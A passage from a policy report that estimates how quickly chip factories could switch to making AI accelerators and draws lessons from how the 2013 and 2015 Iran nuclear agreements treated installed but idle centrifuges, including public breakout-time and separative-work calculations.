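Conversion time is how long a factory would need to switch from making permitted chips to restricted ones. It is the total time for several steps, and the number remaining depends on what the factory has made before.

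1. **A finished design.** A design has to follow the rules of a particular process, so a chip drawn for TSMC cannot simply go to another manufacturer. TSMC now works with customers at least two to three years before production, according to SemiWiki, an industry website. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that leaving TSMC would cost Apple $2 billion to $5 billion in redesign and testing, followed by two to three years of inferior products while the new manufacturer learned to raise its yields.
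2. **A set of photomasks.** An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. A specialised mask shop might take one or two months to make them all, though this varies with the process and the queue.
3. **Wafer processing.** The first wafer has to pass through every step before anyone has a working die. A wafer already printed with the first layers of a phone chip cannot become an accelerator, so conversion begins with new wafers.
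4. **Packaging and memory.** A plant mounts the dies beside HBM and tests the result. JP Morgan's estimate of about three months at TSMC, and eight at SMIC for Huawei's Ascend, covers both this step and wafer processing.

A factory that already makes some accelerators has the design, the masks and a tested recipe. To make more, it only has to switch the next wafers to those masks, and the first extra chips appear about three months later. It may need duplicate masks to raise production further, but it can order them while the first wafers are being processed.

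A factory that makes phone chips on a suitable process but has never made an accelerator would take longer to switch than one that has. If someone else has already designed an accelerator for that process, the factory needs masks and would normally run trial wafers before full production. At TSMC's pace, the masks take one or two months, the trial three, and the first production batch another three. Skipping the trial would save three months but risk a batch of useless wafers.

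| Starting point | What the factory lacks | Rough time to the first extra accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| It already makes the accelerator | Only wafers, memory and packaging | 3 months at TSMC's pace, 8 at SMIC's |
| It makes phone chips, and an accelerator design exists for its process | Photomasks and trial wafers | 4 to 8 months at TSMC's pace |
| It makes phone chips, and no accelerator design exists for its process | A design as well | 2 to 3 years or more |
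| It has no suitable process | The process, many of the tools and perhaps the building | About 5 years |

Only the first row uses a published estimate of the whole interval. The other rows are rough sums from commercial timetables, and a government that cared little about cost or yield might move faster. The five years in the last row are based on Wei's estimate of how long a customer and manufacturer need to choose a technology, test it, prepare capacity and increase production.

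Building and equipping a factory takes up less of those five years than one might expect. Wei said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build, and then more time to reach full production. TSMC broke ground at Fab 18 in January 2018, began installing equipment a year later, and had more than 1,300 tools in place after eight months, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*. More recently, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. By then, an existing factory that changed its masks would have been making accelerators for well over a year.

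The terms of an agreement would affect conversion time. Under a cap on accelerator production, which the MIRI draft allows, factories could keep making some accelerators. They would keep the masks, recipes and experienced staff, so conversion would still take about three months. A complete halt would slow conversion as staff left and processes changed. But a company could store its masks and design files, so a factory that stopped making accelerators last year would still be much closer to resuming than one that had never made them.

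### Packaging and memory as limits

Extra dies become extra accelerators only if a state can also package them and supply the memory. Packaging lines for phone chips are of limited help. Apple's phone chips use a method called InFO, which stacks memory on top of the processor to keep the phone thin. Nvidia's accelerators use CoWoS, which places the processor and HBM side by side on a piece of silicon. TSMC runs the two methods on different lines, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, so chips from a wafer reallocated from Apple to Nvidia need space on a CoWoS line.

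If the factory with 10,000 wafers a month switches entirely to accelerators with two large dies each, its 200,000 good dies a month are enough for 100,000 accelerators. But if the state can package only 30,000 a month and has enough HBM for only 20,000, it will finish 20,000. Those require about 2,000 wafers, so the other 8,000 add nothing to the month's production. Between about 2,000 and 10,000 wafers a month, the number of scanners doesn't affect how many accelerators the state makes.

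If the factory kept running this way for a year, it would accumulate about 1.9 million spare dies, enough for more than 900,000 accelerators. Once the state obtained more memory and packaging, it could finish those accelerators without waiting for new wafers. A memory shortage therefore limits finished accelerators only while it lasts, and inspectors who relied on it would also need to count stored dies.

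Companies disagree with analysts, and sometimes with their own earlier forecasts, about which stage is scarcest. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that wafers were the main constraint and that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing. In July, Wei said that a packaging shortage was limiting customers' growth and that testing machines were also scarce. By September, Chen was reporting shortages of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and of CoWoS. A rule based on which stage was scarcest in March could have been out of date by July.

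Packaging is probably the easier shortage to relieve. Specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the work, and Intel offers a competing method that Amazon and Google have begun to adopt. Wei welcomed that competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Plans under discussion would raise TSMC's CoWoS capacity to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, according to 정.

Packaging lines also have mixed uses, which would complicate counting them. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take a larger share of CoWoS in 2027 because AI agents need more processors. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to compete with Nvidia for capacity at some packaging plants for its most powerful computer chips. A CoWoS line is still a better sign of AI production than a scanner, but it is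 becoming less reliable.

Memory is the harder limit, although memory makers can convert capacity too. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for HBM, measured in bits. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would supply only a little over a quarter of that demand, or about a fifth with the newest generation of HBM, which takes nearly four times as much. The manufacturer would also need equipment to stack the dies and yields high enough to make the stacks worth selling.

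Memory makers have little commercial reason to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become about as profitable. A government that wanted accelerators could order its memory makers to switch anyway, but only if they were able to make HBM. For the United States and South Korea, the memory limit depends partly on price. China depends on CXMT, which is still learning to make HBM in volume. Until it can, converting more of SMIC's phone wafers to AI chips would do little to increase the supply of HBM-based accelerators. One way around the limit is to use slower memory, as Huawei does in the 950PR, but this lowers performance somewhat.

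## How the Iran agreements treated installed but idle centrifuges

In November 2013, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges in its two main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, but only about 9,900 of them were enriching uranium. That month Iran reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The JPOA held both numbers roughly steady while the parties negotiated a full agreement. That agreement, the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), let Iran keep 6,104 centrifuges in the two plants.

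*Uranium*, a chapter of an assessment of the 2015 deal, describes the deal as removing about two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges, or about one-third of those operating. Both figures are correct. A further comparison could exclude the 1,044 remaining centrifuges at Fordow, where Iran could no longer enrich uranium.

| Comparison | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All installed machines, before and after | 19,500 | 6,104 | 69% |
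| Machines enriching before, all installed machines after | 9,900 | 6,104 | 38% |
| Machines enriching before, machines allowed to enrich after | 9,900 | 5,060 | 49% |

Whether the number of installed or operating centrifuges matters more depends on the danger being considered. The assessment put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months, assuming that Iran would use every installed centrifuge, including the idle ones. But the idle centrifuges did not add to Iran's monthly production of enriched uranium.

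A limit on scanners would raise the same problem. In the earlier example of a factory with 100 scanners, 75 were running. A cap of 60 would remove 40% of the installed scanners but reduce the number running by only 20%. A cap of 80 would remove 20% of the installed scanners without reducing wafer output.

### The freeze of 2013

The JPOA had a six-month term that the parties could renew. Its main text says only that Iran would not make "any further advances of its activities" at Natanz and Fordow. The endnotes in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* explain what this commitment meant.

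At Natanz, Iran agreed not to feed uranium gas into centrifuges that were installed but not enriching, and not to install any more. At Fordow, four cascades could continue enriching to no more than 5%, while the other 12 had to stay "in a non-operative state". Iran could replace a centrifuge at either plant only with another of the same type. This mattered because it had already installed about 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m, which *Uranium* predicted would be three to five times as powerful as the first-generation IR-1. None of the IR-2ms in the main plant was enriching. An endnote allowed Iran to build new centrifuges only to replace damaged ones, so it could not use the agreement's six months to build up a reserve.

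These rules blocked the obvious ways to expand enrichment, and Iran did not have to remove any machines. They were fairly easy to check, since inspectors had daily access to surveillance records at both plants. At Natanz, a centrifuge counted as idle if no uranium gas was entering it, so an idle centrifuge could legally be spinning.

Iran could start the idle machines as soon as the agreement lapsed. This weakness was probably acceptable in a six-month arrangement meant to buy time for talks, but it became the main objection when negotiators considered leaving idle machines in place for a decade.

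### The dispute over excess machines

By 2014, most proposals for a final agreement assumed that Iran would operate fewer centrifuges, but there was disagreement over what should happen to the rest. In *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014) argued that Iran should keep 2,000 to 4,000 IR-1s and remove the others from the plants. They feared that Iran could quickly restore a much larger programme if the others stayed in place. Heinonen had been in charge of inspections at the IAEA, and all three wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington.

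One plan for disabling the machines in place was for Iran to stop the centrifuges and move the control panels, power supplies, wiring and frequency converters (which regulate motor speed) to monitored storage elsewhere. The centrifuges would stay in the hall under vacuum to prevent corrosion. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could reverse such steps in two to three months, or possibly less. They wanted a return to the unrestricted programme to take years.

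The estimate was uncertain because nobody had ever disabled a centrifuge plant. The closest precedent was the disabling of North Korea's plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, where North Korea reversed many of the steps faster than American officials had expected.

American negotiators also reportedly considered disconnecting the pipes between centrifuges. A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so unconnected machines are of little use for making a bomb. A JINSA task force led by the former US officials Eric Edelman and Dennis Ross examined the idea in *Centrifuge Cascades and a Final Deal with Iran* (2014) and was sceptical. Experts told the task force that Iran would need from several days to several months to reconnect the pipes and test the cascades.

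The range was wide partly because the only comparable work had been done on a small scale. Under the JPOA, Iran had taken one or two days to remove the pipes linking two pairs of cascades at Fordow, but a cascade has at least ten times as many pipes within it as there are between cascades. Removal also includes decontamination, so reconnection need not take the same time. If "disconnecting" meant only shutting the pipes, Iran could undo it almost immediately. JINSA also noted that Iran could keep adding or upgrading centrifuges as long as it left them unconnected.

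The difference between days and months mattered because the United States wanted a breakout time of six months to a year. A reconnection time of one week would add almost nothing to the breakout time, while three months would add a good deal. All the figures were expert guesses, so a negotiator who relied on the longer ones would have taken a considerable risk.

Albright and colleagues warned that if Iran stored the removed centrifuges on its own territory, it could break the seals and truck them to a secret plant, or reinstall some at a declared plant. The latter would be a serious violation but might provoke a milder response. They preferred to send the excess machines, or at least an important subset of the parts, abroad and keep only enough spares in Iran to cover normal breakage. Removal could also damage the machines. When Iran shut down an IR-1 cascade in 2003, about a third of the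 centrifuges broke, although poor handling and assembly may have been to blame.

### Iran's case against dismantling

Iranian President Hassan Rouhani said in an interview at Davos in January 2014 that Iran would not destroy any of its centrifuges. According to JINSA, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and leading negotiators also said they would never dismantle a single centrifuge or close Fordow.

Their legal argument relied on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The JPOA says that a final agreement would let Iran "fully enjoy" this right, and that once that agreement expired, Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons. If Iran would later be free to run the machines again, it made little sense to destroy them to meet a temporary limit. But the JPOA also calls for a "mutually defined enrichment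 programme" with limits "consistent with practical needs".

The two sides disagreed about those needs. Iranian officials said the country would need more centrifuges, not fewer, to fuel its Bushehr power station once a Russian supply contract ended. Albright and colleagues replied, in effect, that Iran did not need them at the time because it had no way to use large quantities of 3.5% enriched uranium in a reactor.

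Iran also had a practical reason to keep the machines, whether or not its leaders put it this way. The other governments could restore sanctions with a decision, while Iran would need years to rebuild thousands of centrifuges. Keeping the machines made Iran's concession reversible, like the concessions it was receiving. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran would have had less to bargain with if it had kept no spare machines. Iran's opponents saw the idle centrifuges as dangerous because Iran could bring them back into use.

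Albright and colleagues opposed treating the two sides alike. They argued that Iran should make the larger concessions because it had violated its non-proliferation commitments for many years. They also cited the IAEA's assessment that Iran had run a sizeable nuclear weapons programme until 2003.

*The “Dismantlement” SNAFU* (2014), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation within days of Rouhani's interview, noted that a compromise was available. The Center, which supported the negotiations, pointed to a proposal from Albright's own institute. Iran would switch off the excess centrifuges, disable them so that restarting them took at least a month, and store them under monitoring away from the plants. The machines could then serve as spares. Whether this counted as dismantling depended on the definition. The Center thought Rouhani was trying to look tough to a divided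 audience at home, but warned that the more he ruled out dismantling, the harder it could be for him to accept the cuts a final deal would require.

### Six kinds of centrifuge in the 2015 deal

The JCPOA adopted a version of this compromise. Its nuclear rules are in *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), which sets separate rules for centrifuges by location and use. In the table, the number in storage is calculated by subtracting from the counts above, and it excludes machines from the pilot plant at Natanz, where Iran tests new models.

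| Status | Machines | Permitted use | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching at Natanz | Up to 5,060 IR-1s in up to 30 cascades | Enriching uranium to 3.67% | 27, 28 |
| Under test at Natanz | Small numbers of newer models | Testing, without accumulating enriched uranium | 32–39 |
| Idle at Fordow | 696 IR-1s in four cascades | Spares for isotope production | 46, 49 |
| Making isotopes at Fordow | Up to 348 IR-1s in two cascades | Separating stable isotopes, with no uranium | 46, 50 |
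| Disabled in place at Natanz | One IR-1 cascade in the pilot plant | None | 41 |
| In storage at Natanz | About 13,400, mostly IR-1s | Replacing failed machines of the same type | 29, 70 |

The annex required Iran to remove and store the excess centrifuges along with the pipework, valves, pressure sensors and frequency inverters of their cascades, and equipment from one of the stations that collect the enriched gas. In one wing of Fordow, Iran also had to remove the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. To restore a cascade, Iran would therefore have to reinstall the supporting equipment as well as the centrifuges.

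Iran kept all of this equipment in the country, in Hall B of the Natanz plant, next to the hall where the permitted centrifuges were running. The IAEA monitored it continuously. Albright and colleagues had wanted the spares stored away from the enrichment plants. Storing the machines in Hall B made them easier to reinstall, but it also kept them on a site that inspectors could visit daily.

Iran removed 4,112 IR-1s from the main hall at Natanz in about a month, or 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015). At that rate, it needed another month and a half to finish removing IR-1s there. The agreement took full effect in January 2016.

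The annex required the harshest treatment for only one cascade, in the pilot plant. Iran had to remove the cascade's rotors (the spinning parts), controls and electrical systems, and inject epoxy resin into its pipes. The resin ruined the pipes, so Iran could not restart the cascade just by putting the missing parts back. Applied more widely, this treatment would have met many of the objections to disabling machines in place.

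The annex treated Fordow much more mildly. Four of the site's six remaining cascades kept nearly all their equipment, except the pipes that could link one cascade to another. Two of the four had to be kept in "an idle state, not spinning". The other two could keep spinning without uranium until the isotope project was ready, and then had to stop as well. Albright and colleagues had argued against leaving excess machines installed in an enrichment plant, as these 696 centrifuges were. In return for giving up enrichment at Fordow for 15 years, Iran could say that it had not closed the site.

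The isotope cascades used the same kind of centrifuge to separate isotopes of elements other than uranium, for medicine and industry. The annex designated two cascades that had never contained uranium and required changes to their pipework. It also banned all nuclear material from Fordow, so if inspectors found uranium there, Iran had broken the rules, whatever the centrifuges were supposed to be doing.

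### Replacing broken centrifuges

IR-1s break down often, so the agreement had to allow replacements. Without further rules, Iran could have declared working machines broken and moved them elsewhere, or replaced old centrifuges with better ones. The annex therefore required the IAEA to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it. Iran could then replace it with one stored machine of the same type. For 15 years, the IAEA could continuously monitor the stored machines to check that Iran took them only as replacements.

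Iran could resume making IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500 or below. Even then, it could make no more each month than the average number that failed, and could not raise the stock above 500. This rule was unlikely to matter for a long time, because removing the excess machines left about 12,400 IR-1s in storage, or two for every one still installed. To reduce that stock to 500 within ten years, Iran would have had to lose about a fifth of its installed centrifuges every year. (Some of the stored machines were probably unusable, so the real margin was smaller.)

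The rules left Iran with far more spares than it needed for repairs. Albright and colleagues had proposed basing the number on the documented breakage rate and storing or destroying the rest. The JCPOA instead treated all the excess centrifuges as spare parts, which avoided destroying any but left most of the old programme's machines in a hall at Natanz. The safety of this arrangement depended on continued monitoring.

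### Installed and enriching machines after 2018

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then gradually abandoned them and stopped applying the agreement altogether in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022, Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement. The IAEA says it then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and holding, and will never be able to recover the missing information.

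By May 2024, Iran had about 14,600 installed centrifuges, of which about 10,000 were enriching uranium, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024). Almost the same number were enriching in 2013, when Iran had nearly 5,000 more machines installed. By 2024, half of the installed machines were newer models, as were most of the idle ones. Starting every idle cascade would therefore have increased enrichment capacity by about 80%, but the number of enriching machines by only 46%.

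Iran had put some of the old excess centrifuges back into operation. Natanz had 36 cascades of IR-1s, six more than the deal had allowed, and Albright and colleagues report that the additional centrifuges probably came from monitored storage. Nobody outside Iran knows how many it took from storage, because Iran stopped sharing the surveillance data in February 2021. At Fordow, the 1,044 IR-1s that the deal had left idle or assigned to isotope production were enriching uranium to 20%.

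This confirms the warning that Iran could reverse the removal. But sending the old machines abroad would have solved only part of the problem. Nearly 7,400 of the centrifuges installed in 2024 were newer models, and Iran had no more than about 1,400 of these in its plants at the time of the 2015 deal. At least 6,000 must therefore have come from later production or from stocks that Iran had not declared. Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran secretly built many of the IR-2ms before 2016, partly because it installed about 2,600 of them within a few months in 2022 and 2023.

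The 2024 counts also depend on definitions. According to Albright and colleagues, an IAEA footnote separates "operating" centrifuges, which include any that have enriched uranium in the past, from "enriching" ones, which are doing so when inspectors visit. A cascade that ran last year and is idle today would count as operating but not as enriching. For scanners, this report earlier used "operating" more narrowly, to mean only machines now running. The enriching count can also mislead, because it omits a cascade that happens to be off on the day of the visit. Chipmakers' hourly machine records would avoid both problems, if inspectors could trust them.

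Even an accurate count of enriching machines can be a poor guide to output. Between the reports of February and May 2024, Iran installed no new cascades in the main plant at Natanz, and the installed count did not change. The number of cascades enriching uranium there fell 10%, from 51 to 46, but average monthly production of uranium enriched up to 5% fell 27%, from 278 to 204 kilograms. Four of the five cascades that stopped contained IR-2ms, which do more enrichment work than IR-1s, and some cascades may have been off for part of the period between inspections.

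### How fast Iran could install more

Iran's work at Fordow in June 2024 partly shows how quickly it could expand. Iran told the IAEA that it would add eight cascades of IR-6s, another newer model, within three to four weeks. Inspectors found two in place within two days. After about two weeks, Iran had installed four of the eight but had not started them, according to Azernews' *Iran installs half of planned new centrifuges at Fordow, IAEA report* (2024). If the new cascades were the same size as the two IR-6 cascades already at Fordow, Iran had installed about 660 centrifuges in those two weeks.

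Iran was already installing the supporting infrastructure for the eight cascades in May, which gave it a head start. This suggests that centrifuges can be set up fairly quickly once the pipes and wiring are ready, and that the JCPOA was right to require the removal of both. It does not settle the 2014 dispute, because the machines at Fordow were new and Iran still had to test them and bring them into operation.

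A year later, Iran had 125 full-sized cascades in its three working enrichment plants, with more than 20,000 centrifuges in total, according to the IAEA. The installed count had therefore passed its 2013 level.

| Date | Installed | Enriching |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | About 19,500 | About 9,900 |
| JCPOA limits, from January 2016 | 6,104 | 5,060 |
| May 2024 | About 14,600 | About 10,000 |
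| June 2025, before the strikes | More than 20,000 | No total in the IAEA's September report |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; Iran says it has stopped |

The counts for 2013 and the JCPOA limits leave out the pilot plant at Natanz, which held nearly 400 machines at the time of the deal. The later counts include cascades at that plant, and small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

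### After the strikes of 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the strikes had extensively damaged the main plant at Natanz and the underground part of the pilot plant, destroyed the pilot plant's above-ground part, and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (reported in Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Inspectors have not been able to check this on the ground.

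The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges or tell whether Iran had stopped making them or enriching uranium. Iranian officials have said that enrichment has stopped because of the damage to the plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. That is plausible for Natanz and Fordow, but no inspector has confirmed it.

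Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says the site also came under attack.

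The legal limit is now stricter than any in the JCPOA. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency's governing board holds that older UN resolutions requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment have applied again since 28 September 2025. Iran rejects the resolutions as legally void. In June 2026, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal to end the war. It called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium while talks on the nuclear programme continued, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

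Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed plants by November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

If inspectors do return, they can search the known halls for the remains of the 20,000 centrifuges they used to count. Spare machines that were never installed, and so were never in that count, will be harder to account for. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) lists among its open questions how many of these Iran built before the war. A few hundred of them could be enough for a small secret plant, especially if Iran also kept its stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

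## From the number of centrifuges to enrichment capacity

How quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium with a few hundred hidden centrifuges depends on their model and on how enriched the uranium fed into them already is. An IR-1 does a little less than one separative work unit (SWU) a year, and an IR-6 about five. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb takes around 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, but fewer than 100 from uranium enriched to 60%.

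### Calculating separative work

Engineers calculate SWU with a value function, which gives a number to each kilogram of uranium according to the fraction *x* of it that is uranium-235:

**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))**

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches purity in either of them. Separative work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the value of the feed:

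**SWU = product × V(product) + waste × V(waste) − feed × V(feed)**

A plant might make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium and discard waste at 0.3%. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the product or the waste, which determines the masses of feed and waste.

| | Kilograms of uranium | Uranium-235 | V per kilogram | Kilograms × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 25 | 90% | 1.758 | 44 |
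| Waste | 5,431 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 31,345 |
| Feed | 5,456 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 26,566 |

The work comes to 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,800 SWU. The 2015 deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1s, which would need a little over 11 months to do this work at 1 SWU a year each. The IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms refers only to the uranium-235, so it is equivalent to 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90%. Producing that much would take the same machines nearly 13 months.

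An operator in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 0.5% uranium-235, each kilogram of product takes 154 SWU instead of 193, but requires almost twice as much natural uranium.

A stock of low-enriched uranium saves far more time. Centrifuges work with uranium hexafluoride, a gas about two-thirds uranium by weight. A state with 1,240 kilograms of this gas at 3.67% could make the same 27.8 kilograms with about 1,460 SWU if it left the waste at the level of natural uranium. The 5,060 machines would finish in three and a half months. Waste from enriched feed can be richer still. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* mentions scenarios that leave it at 2% and reuse it.

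The 2015 deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67%, enough for about a quarter of the uranium in a bomb. Making the rest from natural uranium would have brought the total work to about 4,400 SWU. That would take ten and a half months at 1 SWU per machine a year, or between 11 and 12 months at 0.9, so the American government's figure of at least 12 months was reasonable for those machines alone. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimated that Iran could cut the time to seven months by reinstalling its stored IR-2ms.

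### The dispute over Fordow in 2009

In September 2009, Western leaders revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier and planned to install 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges there. American officials said the plant was the right size to make enough uranium for a bomb or two a year.

In Nuclear Engineering International, Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists calculated that Fordow would take 3.4 years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, and close to a century to make a year's fuel for a large reactor. They concluded that the plant was too small to make sense unless it had better machines or was one of several similar plants. Their argument depended on their estimate that an IR-1 did 0.44 SWU a year, compared with earlier estimates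 of 1.4 to 3.

The IAEA does not collect figures for separative capacity because it accepts that they are commercial secrets. It does record how much gas enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched the gas is, and how many machines are operating. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, explained how they had used these records to estimate the separative work per machine at Natanz, Iran's main plant. They calculated the total separative work from November 2008 to October 2009 and divided it by the number of machines. They also had to calculate the average enrichment of the waste, which the records did not give. They arrived at 0.46% by assuming that all the uranium-235 in the feed ended up in either the product or the waste.

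Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, estimated that a first bomb would take about one year. They expected new IR-1 cascades at Fordow to achieve 1.0 to 1.5 SWU per machine. Their average for Natanz in 2009 was only 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per machine, but they called this figure "undoubtedly too low" because some machines that the IAEA listed as enriching were unused or broken.

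The two sides also disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs. Barzashka and Oelrich used the IAEA's planning figure. Albright and Brannan cited a range of 15 to 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, depending on the design, and assumed waste at 0.5%. The table applies each estimate of output per centrifuge to 3,000 centrifuges, first with the IAEA's figure and then with 20 kilograms.

| SWU per machine per year | Capacity of 3,000 machines | Time to 27.8 kg, waste at 0.3% | Time to 20 kg, waste at 0.5% |
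|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (Barzashka and Oelrich) | 1,320 SWU | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.0 (Albright and Brannan, low) | 3,000 SWU | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 1.5 (Albright and Brannan, high) | 4,500 SWU | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |

The same 3,000 machines could therefore take from eight months to four years. Barzashka and Oelrich's figure of 3.4 years fits the larger quantity with waste at 0.46%. Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* assumed 16 kilograms per bomb and got results close to those in the last column: the plant would need two years at 0.5 SWU per machine and 1.1 years at 1 SWU.

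Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, defended the larger quantity by arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design. Iran would then lose on design whatever time it saved on enrichment, and it would almost certainly have to carry out a test that others would detect. This is a fair point about the time to a working weapon, but breakout time measures only how long it takes to produce the material.

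### Idle machines and unreliable logbooks

Albright and Brannan's best evidence for idle machines came from Natanz in 2009. Between June and October, the plant produced a steady 2.75 kilograms of low-enriched gas a day, while the number of machines listed as enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Since a fifth of the machines dropped out without reducing production, many of them had probably been contributing little.

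Barzashka and Oelrich replied that any error in the count was too small to matter. Using the lowest count in each period instead of the average raised their estimate only from 0.44 to 0.47. Correcting the count alone would raise the estimate from 0.44 to 1.0 only if 56% of the listed machines had been idle. They also mocked the suggestion that Iran ran fewer machines between inspections, saying that if it were true, the world could stop Iranian enrichment by stopping the inspections.

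They also pointed out that the amount of gas fed into the cascades rose slightly while the number of machines fell, which suggested that the supply of feed was limiting production. This arguably helped the other side, because if Natanz was short of feed, its output per machine understated what the machines could do.

A few days after the first critique, Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, checked the estimate of 0.44 SWU per machine per year against the actual output of Natanz. At that capacity, 3,936 machines would provide 1,732 SWU a year, enough for 704 kilograms of low-enriched gas with waste at 0.4%. Natanz was making gas at a rate of 996 kilograms a year, so they concluded that the estimate was far too low.

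Barzashka and Oelrich answered that the test combined mismatched numbers. It used the machine count from the end of the period, when fewer were listed, and a different figure for the waste. With waste at 0.46% and about 4,480 machines (the average of three counts from May to November), the same 0.44 SWU gives about 880 kilograms. That removes more than half of the discrepancy.

They attributed the rest to errors in Iran's own logbooks, the source of the 996 kilograms. The IAEA's calibrated measurements showed that the logbooks slightly understated the feed and overstated the product by a larger amount. The logbooks also did not account for some uranium that stayed behind in the equipment. Over short periods the errors could be very large. According to the logbooks, output per machine more than doubled in the summer of 2009, from 0.46 to 1.0 SWU, but the calibrated measurements showed an increase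 from 0.43 to 0.49.

### Past performance and potential

Barzashka and Oelrich could be right about Natanz but wrong about Fordow, which Iran did not expect to open until 2011. They assumed that Iran would improve its machines gradually, because it had been running IR-1s for years without fixing their problems. Albright and Brannan expected Iran to apply what it had learned at Natanz, and noted that the theoretical maximum for an IR-1 was 3 SWU a year.

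Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (December 2009) averaged the available estimates and suggested that the truth probably lay between the two sides. The same blog's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (January 2010) listed every published estimate its author could find. The estimates had fallen from 7–15 SWU in March 2003, when inspectors had only just seen the machines, to below 1 SWU by the end of 2009. Many of the higher estimates described the design's theoretical performance rather than what the machines had achieved.

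Later data mostly support Barzashka and Oelrich on 2009. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) put output between February and October 2009 at 0.49 to 0.64 SWU per machine. The range partly reflects the same counting problem. For February to May, they get 0.62 if they divide by the number of machines at the start of the period and 0.49 if they use the number at the end.

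But output per machine rose much faster than Barzashka and Oelrich had expected, to about 0.9 SWU by January 2010. A study by their organisation found that the machines performed 60% better in 2010 than the year before, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*. At 0.9 SWU, Fordow's planned 3,000 machines would need two years to produce the IAEA's quantity, or a little over one year to produce 20 kilograms with richer waste.

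Better engineering may explain only part of the rise. Around that time, the Stuxnet malware destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran switched off many more. Albright and Walrond suggested that the surviving machines had always been the better ones. If so, the average rose because the worst machines were no longer counted. By August 2011, after Iran had brought more cascades back, the average had fallen to 0.74. It never reached Albright and Brannan's range of 1.0 to 1.5. It would have come close in 2010, though, if the calculation had included the roughly 10% of separative work that ended up in slightly enriched gas in the plant's dump tanks.

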